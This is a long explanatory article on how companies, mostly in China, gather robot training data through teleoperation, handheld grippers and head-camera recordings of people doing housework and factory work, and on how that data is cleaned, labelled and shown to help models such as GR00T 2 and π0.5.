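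The software now knows where the gripper should go, but the motors need joint angles. Finding angles that put the gripper in a given position is called inverse kinematics. Take a flat arm with one shoulder joint and one elbow joint. The upper arm has length $l_1$, the forearm has length $l_2$, and the target is a distance $x$ to the right of the shoulder and $y$ above it. The bend at the elbow, $\theta$, is given by

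$$\cos\theta=\frac{x^2+y^2-l_1^2-l_2^2}{2\,l_1 l_2}$$

If both segments are 30 centimetres long and the target is 30 centimetres to the right and 30 centimetres up, the top of the fraction is 900 + 900 − 900 − 900 = 0, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees. It can bend in either direction, with the upper arm pointing right and the forearm up, or the upper arm pointing up and the forearm right. A target 70 centimetres away has no solution, because the arm is only 60 centimetres long.

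A real arm with seven joints usually has endless solutions, since the elbow can swing round while the hand stays still. Zhao, Yu and colleagues choose one by solving

$$\min_{\dot q}\;\sum_i w_i\left\lVert J_i(q)\,\dot q+e_i(q)\right\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad l\le C(q)\,\dot q\le u$$

The joint angles are $q$, and $\dot q$ is how fast they change. Each $e_i$ is the remaining error on one goal, such as the distance between the gripper and its target, and $w_i$ is how much that goal matters. $J_i$ describes how moving the joints changes the error. The second part limits the movement, for example to stop a joint from turning too far. A trainer can also wear a tracker on each elbow, which adds a goal for the robot's elbows and makes its posture more human.

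The calculation becomes unstable when the arm is almost straight, because a small hand movement can then require the joints to move very fast. The software is designed to keep the arm out of such positions, but trainers still have to learn what each robot can do. Zhengzheng found that some awkward movements became easy when she turned the hand over. She said she couldn't have learned this from the documentation.

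### Delay and the missing sense of touch

A trainer who looks through the robot's cameras sees the scene slightly late. *Open-TeleVision*, an influential system (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), gave operators a three-dimensional view from the robot's head while its arms and hands copied their movements. Zhao, Yu and colleagues later measured its video delay at 121.5 milliseconds. Their own software had a delay of 94.5 milliseconds with the same camera and headset, and 82 milliseconds with a different headset.

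*TeleMultiStream* (Lv, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cut the delay for a single camera to a median of 60 milliseconds over a wired network. With three video streams, the delay was 66 to 94 milliseconds, depending on the settings. Sending the operator's hand positions to the robot took less than 2 milliseconds on average, so nearly all the communication delay came from the video.

A gripper moving at 50 centimetres a second travels about 4 centimetres in 82 milliseconds, which is enough to knock over a bottle, so trainers have to slow down near an object. Ze and colleagues' previous system had a total delay of half a second, in which the gripper would travel 25 centimetres. Their new system has a delay of less than a tenth of a second.

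Delay also affects the data. At 30 pictures a second, a delay of 82 milliseconds is about two and a half pictures, so the recording may pair the trainer's movement with a picture they hadn't yet seen. The policy would then learn a slightly wrong connection between the two.

Judging depth is another difficulty. Ze and colleagues asked an expert and a novice to record ten demonstrations with and without a three-dimensional view. Without it, they tended to close the gripper above the object. The expert needed 15 attempts and 106 seconds without the three-dimensional view, compared with 11 attempts and 60 seconds with it. The exact numbers are unreliable because only two people took part, but the type of error makes sense.

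Most trainers also can't feel what the robot is touching. A controller can buzz, but it doesn't push back when the gripper closes on a bottle. A tracking glove alone doesn't solve this because, as *Physical AI* points out, a glove on an empty hand doesn't pick up the robot's contact forces. The trainer has to judge the grip by eye. Tao and colleagues gave their gripper soft finger surfaces that visibly bend when they press on something, so the trainer can see the contact and the wrist camera records it for the policy.

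Some equipment does send forces back to the operator. *Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton* (2026) describes a worn frame with motors that resist the operator's arms when the robot pushes against something. In a box-flipping task, people recorded 3.3 times as many demonstrations per minute with this feedback as without it. With the feedback, they worked at 71 percent of the speed of people using their own hands, including the time to reset the box. Flipping a box depends heavily on force, so the benefit would probably be smaller for picking up a bottle.

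### Headsets, suits, exoskeletons and leader arms

Headsets are a recent addition to teleoperation. Engineers built leader arms as early as 1953 for handling hazardous material. Zhao and colleagues made leader arms affordable for robot learning in 2023 with ALOHA, a set of leader and follower arms. It cost $18,000, or $20,000 with extras such as additional cameras. By November 2024 the parts cost $27,067, according to *ALPHA-α and Bi-ACT Are All You Need* (2024). These prices include the follower arms, which do the work.

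Since ALOHA's leader and follower arms have matching joints, the software can copy the joint angles without inverse kinematics. This makes the arms precise, but a different robot may need a different leader. The operator also has to move the leader arms' weight, so *ALOHA 2* (2024) added a mechanism that supports them.

A headset is cheaper and works with many robots. Ze and colleagues paid about $1,000 for theirs, including the leg trackers but not the robot. The main physical strain comes from holding both arms up, unsupported, for much of the day. The headset weighs about half a kilogram, and a team leader told 钛媒体 that some people can't tolerate wearing it for an hour.

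Motion-capture suits record more of the body. Li and colleagues used one with 17 motion sensors, plus gloves that measured 20 finger movements per hand. They describe motion capture as more precise than tracking a person with an ordinary camera, but it needs special hardware and careful calibration. *CaFe-TeleVision* (2025) rates the sensors as precise and portable, while *Feel Robot Feels* (2026) warns that their readings drift over time. The sensors can still be precise if the trainer recalibrates them often enough. A glove that tracks only the fingers needs a tracker on the wrist to locate the hand in the room.

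Exoskeletons are rigid frames that measure the trainer's joints directly. Li and colleagues built theirs to match each robot's upper body, so they could copy joint angles to the robot, as ALOHA does. But exoskeletons have more parts and must be fitted to each operator, as *DexDirect* (2026) notes, which makes them inconvenient to share. The Shijingshan centre uses exoskeletons alongside its headsets.

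Direct comparisons don't show that either VR controllers or leader arms are clearly better. Tao and colleagues asked 12 people to tidy pillows on a couch and to pour beads from one wine glass into another, after five minutes of practice with each device. Tidying the pillows took 35.3 seconds with leader arms and 39.0 seconds with VR controllers that used a joystick to drive the robot around. Pouring took 36.9 seconds with leader arms and 29.1 seconds with the controllers. People generally preferred the controllers. Their least favorite option was having the robot's base follow their own steps, which made the robot hard to position precisely.

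*KUKAloha* (2026) found the opposite on a construction robot. Operators succeeded in 60 percent of attempts with a leader arm but only 35 percent with a VR or augmented-reality interface, where 55 percent of attempts had collisions. The task required accurate movements in a tight space, which makes delay and shaky control matter more.

Which device works better also depends on the type of movement. In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (Aoki and Itadera, 2026), 23 people operated a robot arm with a VR controller and with a 3D mouse, a small desktop device that the user pushes and twists. They pressed more buttons with the controller but turned more knobs with the mouse, because turning a knob halfway round with the controller took large or repeated wrist movements. They rated the controller as more physically demanding in both tasks.

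Operators can reduce the strain by wearing the headset around the neck. Tao and colleagues do this when the operator is close enough to watch the robot directly. The headset still tracks the controllers, but the operator avoids the video delay that causes dizziness. In Ze and colleagues' test, the expert recorded ten demonstrations in 43 seconds when standing beside the robot, compared with 60 seconds when looking through its cameras. However, a trainer watching the robot directly may see something hidden from its cameras, such as a cup behind its arm. The policy then has to learn the movement without information the trainer used.

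All of these methods are slow compared with doing the task directly. The 12 people in Tao and colleagues' study tidied the pillows in 8.4 seconds when they wore grippers on their own hands, without operating a robot.

### How much of a day's work counts

Zhu Mianrui makes oatmeal with a robot at a data-collection site in Shanghai. In each attempt, the robot opens a lid, scoops out oats, pours in water and stirs. Zhu and the robot do this about 300 times a day, and the task is complete when they have more than 1,000 valid recordings, according to *超100万个岗位,来了!又一万亿级大市场* (2026) by 央视财经, the finance arm of China's state broadcaster.

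The number of days this takes is

$$D=\frac{N}{a\,p}$$

where $N$ is the number of valid recordings needed, $a$ is the number of attempts per day and $p$ is the share that pass. The report on Zhu gives no pass rate. A trainer at another company, who used handheld grippers, told 钛媒体 that 85 percent was the minimum there. If Zhu's rate is the same, 300 attempts give 300 × 0.85 = 255 valid recordings a day, and 1,000 take 1,000 ÷ 255 = 3.9 days, or about four. At 60 percent they would take five and a half days. Even with no failures at all, they would still take more than three.

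Chen Wenhai, 23, wears a headset and a motion-capture suit to train robots at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Wuhan. He has guided one through grinding coffee beans and pouring hot water for an Americano. Only about three and a half hours of his eight-hour day produce usable data, according to Xinhua's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* (2026). He spends the rest correcting movements and repeating attempts.

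Both figures can be true, because a high pass rate can go with a low share of usable time. If Zhu also works eight hours and gets three and a half usable hours from 255 valid recordings, each recording would last about 49 seconds. The 45 failed attempts would take another 37 minutes if they were equally long, leaving almost four hours for resetting the oats, preparing the robot, and breaks. In this example, a faster way to reset the scene would save far more time than eliminating every mistake.

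Tan records single grasps, which take much less time than the oatmeal task, and the Workers' Daily feature describes thousands of recordings in a day. Comparing trainers by their number of recordings is therefore misleading unless their tasks are similar.

### What spoils an attempt

At Zhu's site, the robot must not jump or stall as it moves, and a recording that exceeds the time limit is invalid. Missed grasps can also spoil an attempt. Each of these problems shows up differently in the data.

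| Problem | Common causes | What the recording contains |
|---|---|---|
| Jerk | Lost tracking, a network fault, or an arm that is almost straight | A sudden jump in position or joint angle from one row to the next |
| Pause | The trainer hesitates, or the equipment stalls | Many nearly identical rows and pictures |
| Overrun | Slow movements or repeated corrections | Too much time between the first and last timestamps |
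| Missed grasp | The gripper closes too high or too far to one side | The gripper closes further than the object's width, and the object stays where it was |

At 50 rows a second, a hand moving at 30 centimetres a second travels 6 millimetres between rows. A jump of 5 centimetres would mean the hand had briefly reached 2.5 metres a second, which is very unlikely while someone is stirring oatmeal. Pauses need a closer look, because a frozen video can look like a pause. If the joint angles keep changing while the picture doesn't, the video has frozen and the recording is useless.

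A small mistake in one recording would probably do no harm, but a habit can appear in hundreds of recordings, and the robot can learn it. Zhengzheng sometimes closed the gripper on empty air without noticing, and the robot trained on her recordings developed a similar twitch. Some of her colleagues started with their hands slightly too high, and the robot learned to do the same.

A missed grasp is worth keeping if the trainer recovers and completes the task in the same recording, since this teaches the robot what to do after a similar slip. The robot's cameras need to show the problem clearly, and the trainer has to fix it using the robot. If someone stands a fallen bottle up by hand, the recording shows a fix that the robot can't make itself. An attempt that ends with the bottle on the floor isn't a recovery, and Ze and colleagues removed such failures from their data.

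Zhao, Yu and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of two robot arms folding a small carpet, and kept some in which the operator had to grip the carpet again or move it back into place. They used the recordings to fine-tune an existing model, which then folded carpets for 30 minutes without a failure. When a gripper lost hold of the carpet, the robot gripped it again without help. The team didn't train a version without the operator's recoveries, so it is unclear how much they contributed. The model may already have learned to retry from its earlier training.

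In some versions of DAgger, the method of correcting a half-trained policy, trainers take over only when the robot makes a mistake and then hand back control. Lv and colleagues point out that this needs a fast connection, because any delay in seeing a mistake delays the correction.

A strict time limit gives trainers a reason to start again after a mistake instead of recovering from it. Recovering from a dropped spoon might add ten seconds to Zhu's oatmeal task, and under the site's rules, a recording that runs over the limit is invalid however well the recovery went. A company that wants recordings of recoveries would have to allow extra time for them.

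## Recording people without a robot

A teleoperator can work no faster than the robot. Companies can avoid this limit by recording a person doing the task without a robot, either with a handheld gripper or with their own hands while wearing a head camera. With no robot to transport, trainers can also record in homes, shops and factories. But a person's movements aren't robot commands, so developers have to convert the recordings before a robot can learn from them, and some information is never recorded.

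### Handheld grippers

The "Universal Manipulation Interface data collectors" in the job adverts are named after a device that Cheng Chi and colleagues published in 2024. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a handheld gripper with two parallel jaws that tracks its own movement. To record a demonstration, the trainer might close the jaws on a toy car, carry it to a box and let go. The device is shaped roughly like the robot's gripper, so developers can use its path as the path for the robot's gripper to follow.

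Lin, Hu and colleagues used handheld grippers for their comparison of more rooms with more repetitions. A more recent test involved GR00T 2, a robot model that the American chipmaker NVIDIA announced in November 2026. 虎嗅网 reported that a robot arm learned from handheld-gripper demonstrations alone how to assemble a toy truck, and succeeded in 60 percent of attempts. The model had already trained on a huge amount of other data, so the gripper demonstrations don't fully explain the result.

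Trainers often wear cameras as well. For 钛媒体's *在家上班，我的老板是机器人* (2026), a reporter spent ten days recording at home with two grippers, a helmet and three iPhones, which she wore on her head and wrists. She first trained in a dim guesthouse, where three or four people in each room folded clothes, picked up blocks and made paper planes, repeating each task at least 20 times. The instructor wanted dozens of videos of every task, ideally about three minutes long.

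The jaws are much clumsier than fingers. The reporter's team leader had to approve her tasks in advance, and she could not wash dishes because of the equipment. Three days into the project, the client changed its requirements. Sorting and stacking no longer counted, and the collectors had to apply stickers and peel tangerines instead. The reporter bought children's pens, stickers and card that she had no other use for.

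Other collectors get simpler assignments. *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* (Hu, 2026) describes a mother of two who follows daily instructions to pick up objects around her home with a gripper. One day in May, she recorded herself picking up clothing bags, building blocks and toy cars while her children slept.

### Head cameras and sensor gloves

A head camera leaves both hands free, so people can wear one while doing their usual job. 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, describes a sewing-machine operator whose factory gave nearly all its workers a camera on a headband. They continue to spread, fold and stitch cloth, and the factory pays them a little extra for wearing the camera.

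A camera alone gives limited information about the fingers, especially when the hand or an object hides them, so some companies add sensor gloves. For 钛媒体's *我每天做8小时家务，给机器人当燃料* (2026), a reporter did a trial shift in Beijing wearing sensor gloves, hand cameras, several position trackers and a cycling helmet with an action camera. The set cost about 100,000 yuan.

The gloves came in one size, so the managers felt each applicant's hands and turned away people whose fingers were too long, too short, too fat or too soft. One woman's little finger was so short that the sensor bunched up at the joint, and the software couldn't reproduce how her finger bent. Those who passed had to hold both hands level in front of their chest while a partner adjusted a virtual hand on a screen. During the reporter's eight-hour trial shift, the trackers kept disconnecting and the sensors lost their shape. Equipment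 problems took up nearly half of the shift.

Gloves give more detail about each movement, but at this site they greatly reduced the number of movements people could record. A plain camera may be better for a company that mainly wants examples from many homes.

### A home collector's day

Wang Xiaohua, 62, lives in Baicheng, in the north-eastern province of Jilin, and calls her part-time job "housework with pay". Beijing Daily's *数据采集员上岗给机器人当“老师”* (2026) reported that she heard about the job in conversation after retiring, registered locally, received a light headband with a camera and opened an account on the company's online platform.

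Each day she accepts a household task on the platform, such as cooking, wiping a table, folding clothes or washing dishes. She does the task with the camera on, and the device uploads the recording automatically. The company checks it, and the next day she learns how many effective hours she has, which determine her pay. The recordings go to Jiyuan Zhihang, a data company in Beijing.

This routine is much simpler than a session with a robot, but the feedback comes late. If Wang's camera points slightly too high, she may record for hours before she learns that her hands were out of frame.

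The share of footage that passes varies. 易 tried a crowdsourcing platform run by Mifeng, a data company that grew out of the robot maker AgiBot, and recorded about 30 minutes of tasks such as wiping a table, of which the platform accepted a little over 20. The reporter who used grippers at home found that, at first, three hours of usable footage took at least six hours of work.

### The filming rules

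Collectors have to keep their heads steady. One young man told Beijing Daily that large head movements could invalidate his recordings. These movements blur the picture and can take the hands out of view. They also make the hands harder to track, because objects in the picture appear to move whenever the camera does.

Collectors have to keep their hands in view for a similar reason. Kareer and colleagues asked theirs to do this because it improved the hand tracking. If a hand disappears behind a cupboard door, the software has to estimate its position or discard that part of the recording.

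People have to move more slowly than they would in normal housework. When the reporter in Beijing picked up a pillow at her usual pace, her team leader said that the video was blurring and the sensors wouldn't keep up. When she slowed down, he told her she was too stiff and should move slowly but like a person. He also banned shaking out towels and quilts, because the equipment had no camera or sensor on the forearm and couldn't record that movement properly.

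Faces and voices can spoil a recording, as Nuannuan found in Shenzhen. According to 虎嗅网, the rule against them is meant to keep the data clean rather than to protect privacy. When the person recording turns to answer somebody, the camera leaves the task and picks up a movement unrelated to shopping or folding. The rule may also keep some bystanders out of footage they never agreed to appear in, although footage of a home can reveal a lot about a family without showing anyone's face.

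Collectors also have to keep changing the scene. The reporter with the grippers had to reposition the clothes for almost every video and change her tablecloth, preferably to a bright one, every ten videos. A new tablecloth costs far less than recording in another kitchen, but adds much less variety. Hu interviewed Wang Yanan, a former delivery rider who can record more than 200 clips a day in a home. His clients often want the same task recorded in several places, so he may fold clothes on a bed, beside a sofa and next to a washing machine. This fits Lin, Hu and colleagues' finding that varied objects and rooms are valuable.

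### From Suqian's kitchens to the street

The e-commerce company JD.com has the largest Chinese plan. The company is working with the government of Suqian, its founder's home city, to generate 10 million hours of robot training data in two years, Rest of World reported. Residents of a "data collection neighborhood" earn money by filming their housework, and workers at an elderly care home and a kiwifruit farm wear head cameras on the job. JD.com eventually wants 100,000 of its own employees and 500,000 other people to take part. According to 易, the company announced the plan in April 2026 and developed its own camera, the JoyEgoCam, for it.

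Ten million hours is more than 3,000 times the length of the recordings in AgiBot World. Reaching that total in two years would take about 13,700 hours of recording a day, which around 2,300 people could supply if each produced six usable hours a day. Divided among 600,000 people, the total is less than 17 hours each. JD.com therefore doesn't need 600,000 people to reach its target for hours. A better reason to recruit them is the variety of their homes, tools and habits, but the company would have to make sure that a few thousand regulars didn't supply most of the recordings.

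Factories provide recordings of work that would be hard to stage. Two data suppliers in Guangdong province told Rest of World they were working with dozens of electronics and packaging factories, where workers wear head cameras and wrist sensors. Some factory owners have refused because they fear the equipment will slow workers down. Carson Lin, a supplier in Dongguan, offers owners payment and tells them the trained robots will one day work in their factories.

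The street cleaners in Physen AI's project record outdoors. A training ground can imitate a kitchen fairly well, but it would be hard to reproduce all the ways an electric bike can cut across a cleaner's path. Recordings from the street show how an experienced cleaner reacts when this happens. Recording there also makes the rule about faces and voices much harder to follow.

Some companies want to do without special cameras. In February 2026, researchers at the technology company Ant Group proposed using an ordinary smartphone on a neck mount, with software to filter and label the video, 易 reported. Outside China, the American robot maker Figure opened a platform in August where people earn money by filming chores, and by October it had received 37.5 million clips, according to its founder.

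### Turning video into training data

A head-camera video contains no joint angles or gripper commands. Developers first have to cut it into usable clips. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with about 18,000 hours of first-person video and kept around 1,850. They removed clips in which the picture, the hand positions or the camera's path was unusable. They also cut long recordings into complete actions, each with a recognisable goal and a visible end.

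Next, software estimates where the hands are. Kareer and colleagues located 17 points on the hands in three dimensions. These positions are relative to the camera, which moves with the wearer's head. Suppose someone holds a cup still, half a metre from the camera, and turns their head 10 degrees to the left. The cup appears to move nearly 9 centimetres to the right. To correct for this, a second program works out the camera's own movement from the surroundings. The position of the hand in the room is then

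$$p_{\text{hand}}=p_{\text{camera}}+R_{\text{camera}}\,h$$

where $h$ is the hand's position as seen from the camera, and $p_{\text{camera}}$ and $R_{\text{camera}}$ are the camera's position and orientation in the room. An error in the camera's path becomes an error in the hand's path.

The robot will be working in a different room, so the hand's exact position in Wang's kitchen is of no use to it. Yuan and colleagues instead record how far the wrist has moved since the start of a chunk:

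$$\Delta p_w(t)=R_{c,0}^{\top}\left(p_w(t)-p_w(0)\right)$$

Here $p_w(t)$ is the wrist's position in the room at time $t$, and $R_{c,0}^{\top}$ rotates the movement so that "forward" means the direction the camera was facing at time 0. If Wang reaches 20 centimetres forward for a cup, the result is 20 centimetres forward whether she is facing the window or the door.

For the fingers, they use positions relative to the wrist:

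$$p_{f|w}(t)=R_w(t)^{\top}\left(p_f(t)-p_w(t)\right)$$

The fingertip's position in the room is $p_f(t)$, and $R_w(t)^{\top}$ removes the effect of the wrist's orientation. A pinch then produces the same numbers at the top of a cupboard as on the floor. Each wrist and fingertip takes nine numbers, three for position and six for orientation. Two hands have 12 of these points, which makes 108 numbers per time step. The same 108 numbers describe the robot's hands, so one model can learn from both human and robot data.

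Many robots have a gripper with two jaws instead of a hand. For these, Kareer and colleagues combined points on the person's palm, middle finger and ring finger into a single position and orientation for the gripper. They used the movement of the head camera to approximate how a wheeled robot's base should move. But they couldn't reliably tell how far a hand had closed around an object, so they left out the command to open or close the gripper, which the robot had to learn from teleoperation.

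The last step is to describe what happens in the recordings. Kareer and colleagues' annotators labelled the short steps within a task, with a description for each arm. Yuan and colleagues had a vision-language model write the captions. To test whether the detail mattered, they cut each caption to one verb and one noun, such as "fold towel". Models trained with the detailed captions predicted robot movements more accurately than models trained with the short ones.

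Recordings from handheld grippers need less of this processing because the software doesn't have to estimate the shape of a hand, and the jaws already match the robot's. Developers still have to cut and label the clips and make sure the robot can follow the path, since a trainer can reach behind a kettle at an angle that a robot's elbow doesn't allow.

### What the camera misses

The sewing-machine operator feels with her fingertips whether two pieces of cloth line up, and adjusts her grip accordingly. The camera records the adjustment but not how hard she pressed or what she felt. 易 concludes that a robot might watch thousands of hours of sewing and still be unable to sew a garment.

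Unlike a headset, a handheld gripper lets the trainer feel when its jaws touch an object, so the trainer is less likely to crush it. But the recording includes the force only if the gripper has a sensor to measure it.

Hands can also do things that grippers can't. A person can pick up a second sock while holding the first against their palm, or roll a pen between their fingers. A robot with a two-jaw gripper has to do the task another way, which the video doesn't show. Even a five-fingered robot hand may have different proportions and a smaller range of movement than a human hand.

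These gaps are one reason buyers pay less per hour for this data than for teleoperation data. The video is still useful because it shows which object to pick up, where it should go and what to do next.

### Does human video improve robots?

NVIDIA's results for GR00T 2 are the most prominent evidence that it does. 虎嗅网 reported that NVIDIA trained the model on about 403,000 hours of first-person video, 10,000 hours of handheld-gripper demonstrations and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. People without a robot supplied nearly 95 percent of those hours. As NVIDIA increased the human video from none to the full amount, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50 to 70 percent. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't success rates.

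GR00T 2 is a world-action model, which predicts what the camera will see next as well as how the robot should move. It can learn how a part moves from a video of a person pushing it into a slot, even if the video contains no robot commands. Ordinary human video is therefore more useful to it than to a model that predicts only actions.

*Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's own announcement, gave results for 50 tasks. Without any demonstrations of those tasks, the model completed 40 of them at least once. 虎嗅网 put its average success rate without demonstrations at 40 percent, which is compatible with NVIDIA's figure because a robot can complete a task once and still fail most of its attempts. In NVIDIA's results, the average success rate was 71 percent with one demonstration per task and 95 percent with five. The five demonstrations of a task took less than three minutes of robot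 time.

NVIDIA reported that its GR00T N1.5 model succeeded with unfamiliar objects in 15 percent of attempts, and in 55 percent after further training that included human videos of those objects. The extra training also used a small number of robot demonstrations, so the video may not account for the whole increase. In April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a later model, GR00T N1.7, which had trained on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video, and reported that adding more video made robots predictably better at handling objects.

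Kareer and colleagues, who worked mainly at Physical Intelligence, tested whether a robot could learn something that only the human recordings showed. They used π0.5, a predecessor of the company's π0.7 model. People wearing head cameras recorded five hours of sorting eggs by colour and three hours each of tidying a spice rack, tidying a dresser and clearing a table. The researchers trained one version of the model on teleoperation data from similar tasks and another on an equal mix of that data and the human recordings.

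| Task | What only the human recordings showed | Robot data only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | An unfamiliar home | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser | An unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

Trainers had already used teleoperation to teach the robot to put eggs in cartons, but not to sort them, so it placed them more or less at random. After training on the human recordings, it placed an average of four more eggs correctly. It had learned the sorting rule from people, while still relying on other robot data for how to grip an egg.

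The video also helped with the movements themselves. The tidying robots used one part of the model to choose the next step and another to carry it out. When only the part that chose the steps had trained on human video, a robot told to pick up a spice bottle might reach for one already on the tray. The robots performed best when both parts had trained on the video.

Models with little or no varied robot training gained nothing from the human recordings. Large gains appeared only after a model had trained on most of the available variety of robot scenes and tasks. For the dresser, the recordings didn't help even a model trained on half of that variety, and may have made it worse. A company therefore can't avoid teleoperation just by buying headbands, because it first needs a model trained on varied robot data.

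Kareer and colleagues also compared the human recordings with a similar amount of data from the robot itself. The two were about equally useful for the eggs and the dresser, but the robot's own data was clearly better for clearing a table. Seven and a half hours of recordings from a different type of robot also helped with the table, but less than the robot's own data did. In that sense, the human recordings worked rather like data from another type of robot. Adding small cameras to the collectors' wrists improved results for the dresser and the table but made little difference to the other tasks.

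Yuan and colleagues tested which movements improve with more human video. They trained a vision-language-action model and a world-action model with 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 percent of their human video, keeping the amount of robot training fixed. On recordings from a real two-handed robot, a hundredfold increase in human video reduced the error in predicting wrist movement by about a fifth for both models. The errors for wrist rotation and finger positions showed no consistent improvement. The researchers suspect that the models can learn only large movements from the video because human and robot hands differ and hand tracking makes mistakes.

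They then tested the models in simulated kitchens. Success rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent for the vision-language-action model and from 39.6 to 45.4 percent for the world-action model. Each test had 240 attempts, so the models succeeded 13 and 14 more times, respectively. Either increase could be due to chance, though it is somewhat reassuring that both models improved. Yuan and colleagues' largest set of human video was less than 1/200 the size of NVIDIA's, so their modest gains don't contradict the larger ones for GR00T 2.

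The variety of the video mattered in this study too. The error in predicting wrist movement was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high when the researchers used human video from a single source instead of a similar amount from several. They cautioned that the robot data also differed between the two conditions, so the source of the video may not explain the whole gap.

Alan Fern called the industry's bet on data unproven before NVIDIA announced GR00T 2. Rest of World reported that he doubted whether teleoperation and first-person video could produce robots that work in arbitrary environments. The newer results make it hard to deny that human video helps, but they don't settle his question, because they come from chosen sets of tasks and no robot was tested for a month in an unfamiliar home. 虎嗅网 likewise noted that GR00T 2 had not yet been shown to work reliably for long periods in complex industrial settings.

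Each of the three ways of recording is best suited to a different job.

| Method | Equipment | What the recording captures | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot, and a headset with controllers, an exoskeleton or leader arms | The robot's own camera pictures, joint angles, gripper states and commands | Teaching a particular robot to do a task reliably |
| Handheld gripper | One or two grippers with cameras, often with a head camera | The path of a gripper and a close view of the objects, but no robot joint angles | Picking, placing and folding in many different rooms |
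| First-person recording | A head or chest camera, sometimes with wrist cameras or sensor gloves | Natural hand movements, the order of steps and the surroundings, but little or nothing about force | Pretraining on a wide range of tasks, and introducing new objects, homes or rules |

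## Checking recordings and testing the trained robot

A training ground with a few dozen robots can record more than a terabyte of data a day, but developers can't use most of it straight away. *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), a report on training grounds by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, and two partners, warns that a site records more than a developer can train on. Staff have to line up the data from different sensors, throw out faulty recordings, cut the rest into steps and label them. Developers then train a policy, test it on a real robot, work out why it fails and order more recordings.

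### Lining up the sensors

A robot's cameras, joint sensors and touch sensors take readings at different rates, so software timestamps each reading and groups the ones that belong together. A draft revision of *具身智能语料库建设导则*, a 2024 guideline from Shanghai's AI industry association, defines a group as everything the sensors produce within one frame. It gives the length of a frame as 100 milliseconds at 30 frames a second, which appears to be a mistake, because a frame at that rate lasts about 33. A hand moving at 30 centimetres a second travels 1 centimetre in 33 milliseconds and 3 centimetres in 100, which could affect whether it touches a cup's handle or misses it.

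A program can easily check that every timestamp is present and in order, but this doesn't catch a camera whose clock runs a tenth of a second late. A better check compares the commands with the movement that follows them. If the trainer told the arm to go up, the joint readings should show it going up shortly afterwards. According to CAICT's report, Alibaba's Qwen team ran a check of this kind on data from one make of robot arm in RoboMIND, an open dataset, and 81 percent of that arm's data failed.

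### Throwing out faulty recordings

Software is good at finding sudden jumps, frozen pictures and overruns, because they show up in the numbers. It is worse at judging whether the robot did the task, since a gripper that closed to the right width may be holding the wrong bottle. A person watching the video would notice the wrong bottle immediately, but wouldn't see a 50-millisecond delay and would probably start to miss other things after several hundred nearly identical clips.

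Reviewers also can't watch every recording. According to CAICT's report, a training ground produces hundreds to thousands of hours of recordings a day. A reviewer who watches at double speed for six hours a day gets through 12 hours of video, so checking 1,000 hours a day would take more than 80 reviewers. The report recommends automatic tools for the basic, repetitive checks.

One Beijing training base checks whether each recorded movement is complete, whether the labels are accurate, and whether the scenes vary enough to help a robot cope with new ones. It reports problems to the people who plan and make the recordings. Reviewers have to judge variety across the whole collection, and the number of hours is a poor guide to it. In *从“采得多”到“用得上”* (2026), a column republished by the Chinese technology site DoNews, Yao Maoqing, chair of the data company Mifeng, says hours measure production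 capacity, not quality.

Sites have different rules for imperfect attempts. Some throw out only complete failures and keep clumsy successes, while others delete everything that departs from the instructions. More sites now keep failures on purpose, along with what happened just before and after, and any moment when a person took over. If a developer merges data from two sites with different rules, "success" may mean different things in each half. The rules also affect what collectors earn, since many companies pay only for recordings that pass.

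Before the data leaves the site, staff have to mask private details such as faces and, in factories, parts of the production process that the owner wants to keep secret.

### Cutting and labelling

A recording of someone making oatmeal contains several steps, such as opening the jar, scooping the oats and pouring the water. CAICT's report describes three ways to divide the recording. Annotators can cut it into basic skills like "grasp" and "lift", write a sentence for each stretch of time, or use logical statements such as "the lid is off the jar".

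Annotators for Ego4D, a collection of 3,670 hours of first-person video, had no fixed vocabulary. One might write that the left hand steadies a potato while the right hand starts slicing. This is more detailed than "cut potato", but another annotator may describe the same movement in quite different words.

Annotators can also disagree about where a step ends. One might end a grasp when the fingers touch the bottle, and another when the bottle leaves the table. If those moments are half a second apart in a video recorded at 30 frames a second, the labels on 15 frames depend on who annotated them. A company can settle this with a written rule, but another company may use a different one.

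Some sites spread the labelling across many people. JD.com's data centre, for example, can have nearly 10,000 people labelling at once through the company's own platform. Software can also suggest labels, but a person still has to catch plausible mistakes, such as "places cup on shelf" when the cup fell off a moment later.

Buyers have started to specify how accurate the labels must be. *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a list of wanted datasets on the website of Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, includes a request for robot and first-person data with masked faces and labels that are 99 percent accurate. Another request is for gripper data with labels that mark errors as well as tasks.

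### Which demonstrations are worth keeping

A recording can pass all these checks even if the trainer fumbles. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of operator skill in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, the study behind a set of simulated tasks called robomimic. For most tasks, they had 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator and 300 from six other people, two of whom were good, two average and two poor.

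In a task of fitting a square nut over a rod, a simple policy succeeded in about 79 percent of attempts after training on the expert's demonstrations and about 53 percent after training on the mixed group's, although the mixed set was 50 percent larger. A policy with a memory of earlier time steps succeeded in about 84 percent of attempts with the expert's data and 78 percent with the mixed data, so a better training method made up for much of the difference between operators. The comparison doesn't isolate skill, because the six people in the mixed group also picked up the nut in different ways.

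Sorting people into good and poor operators is a crude way to choose recordings, since a poor operator has good attempts too. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, scored each demonstration separately. Their score estimates how much a demonstration adds to the mutual information between situations $S$ and actions $A$ in the whole dataset:

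$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$$

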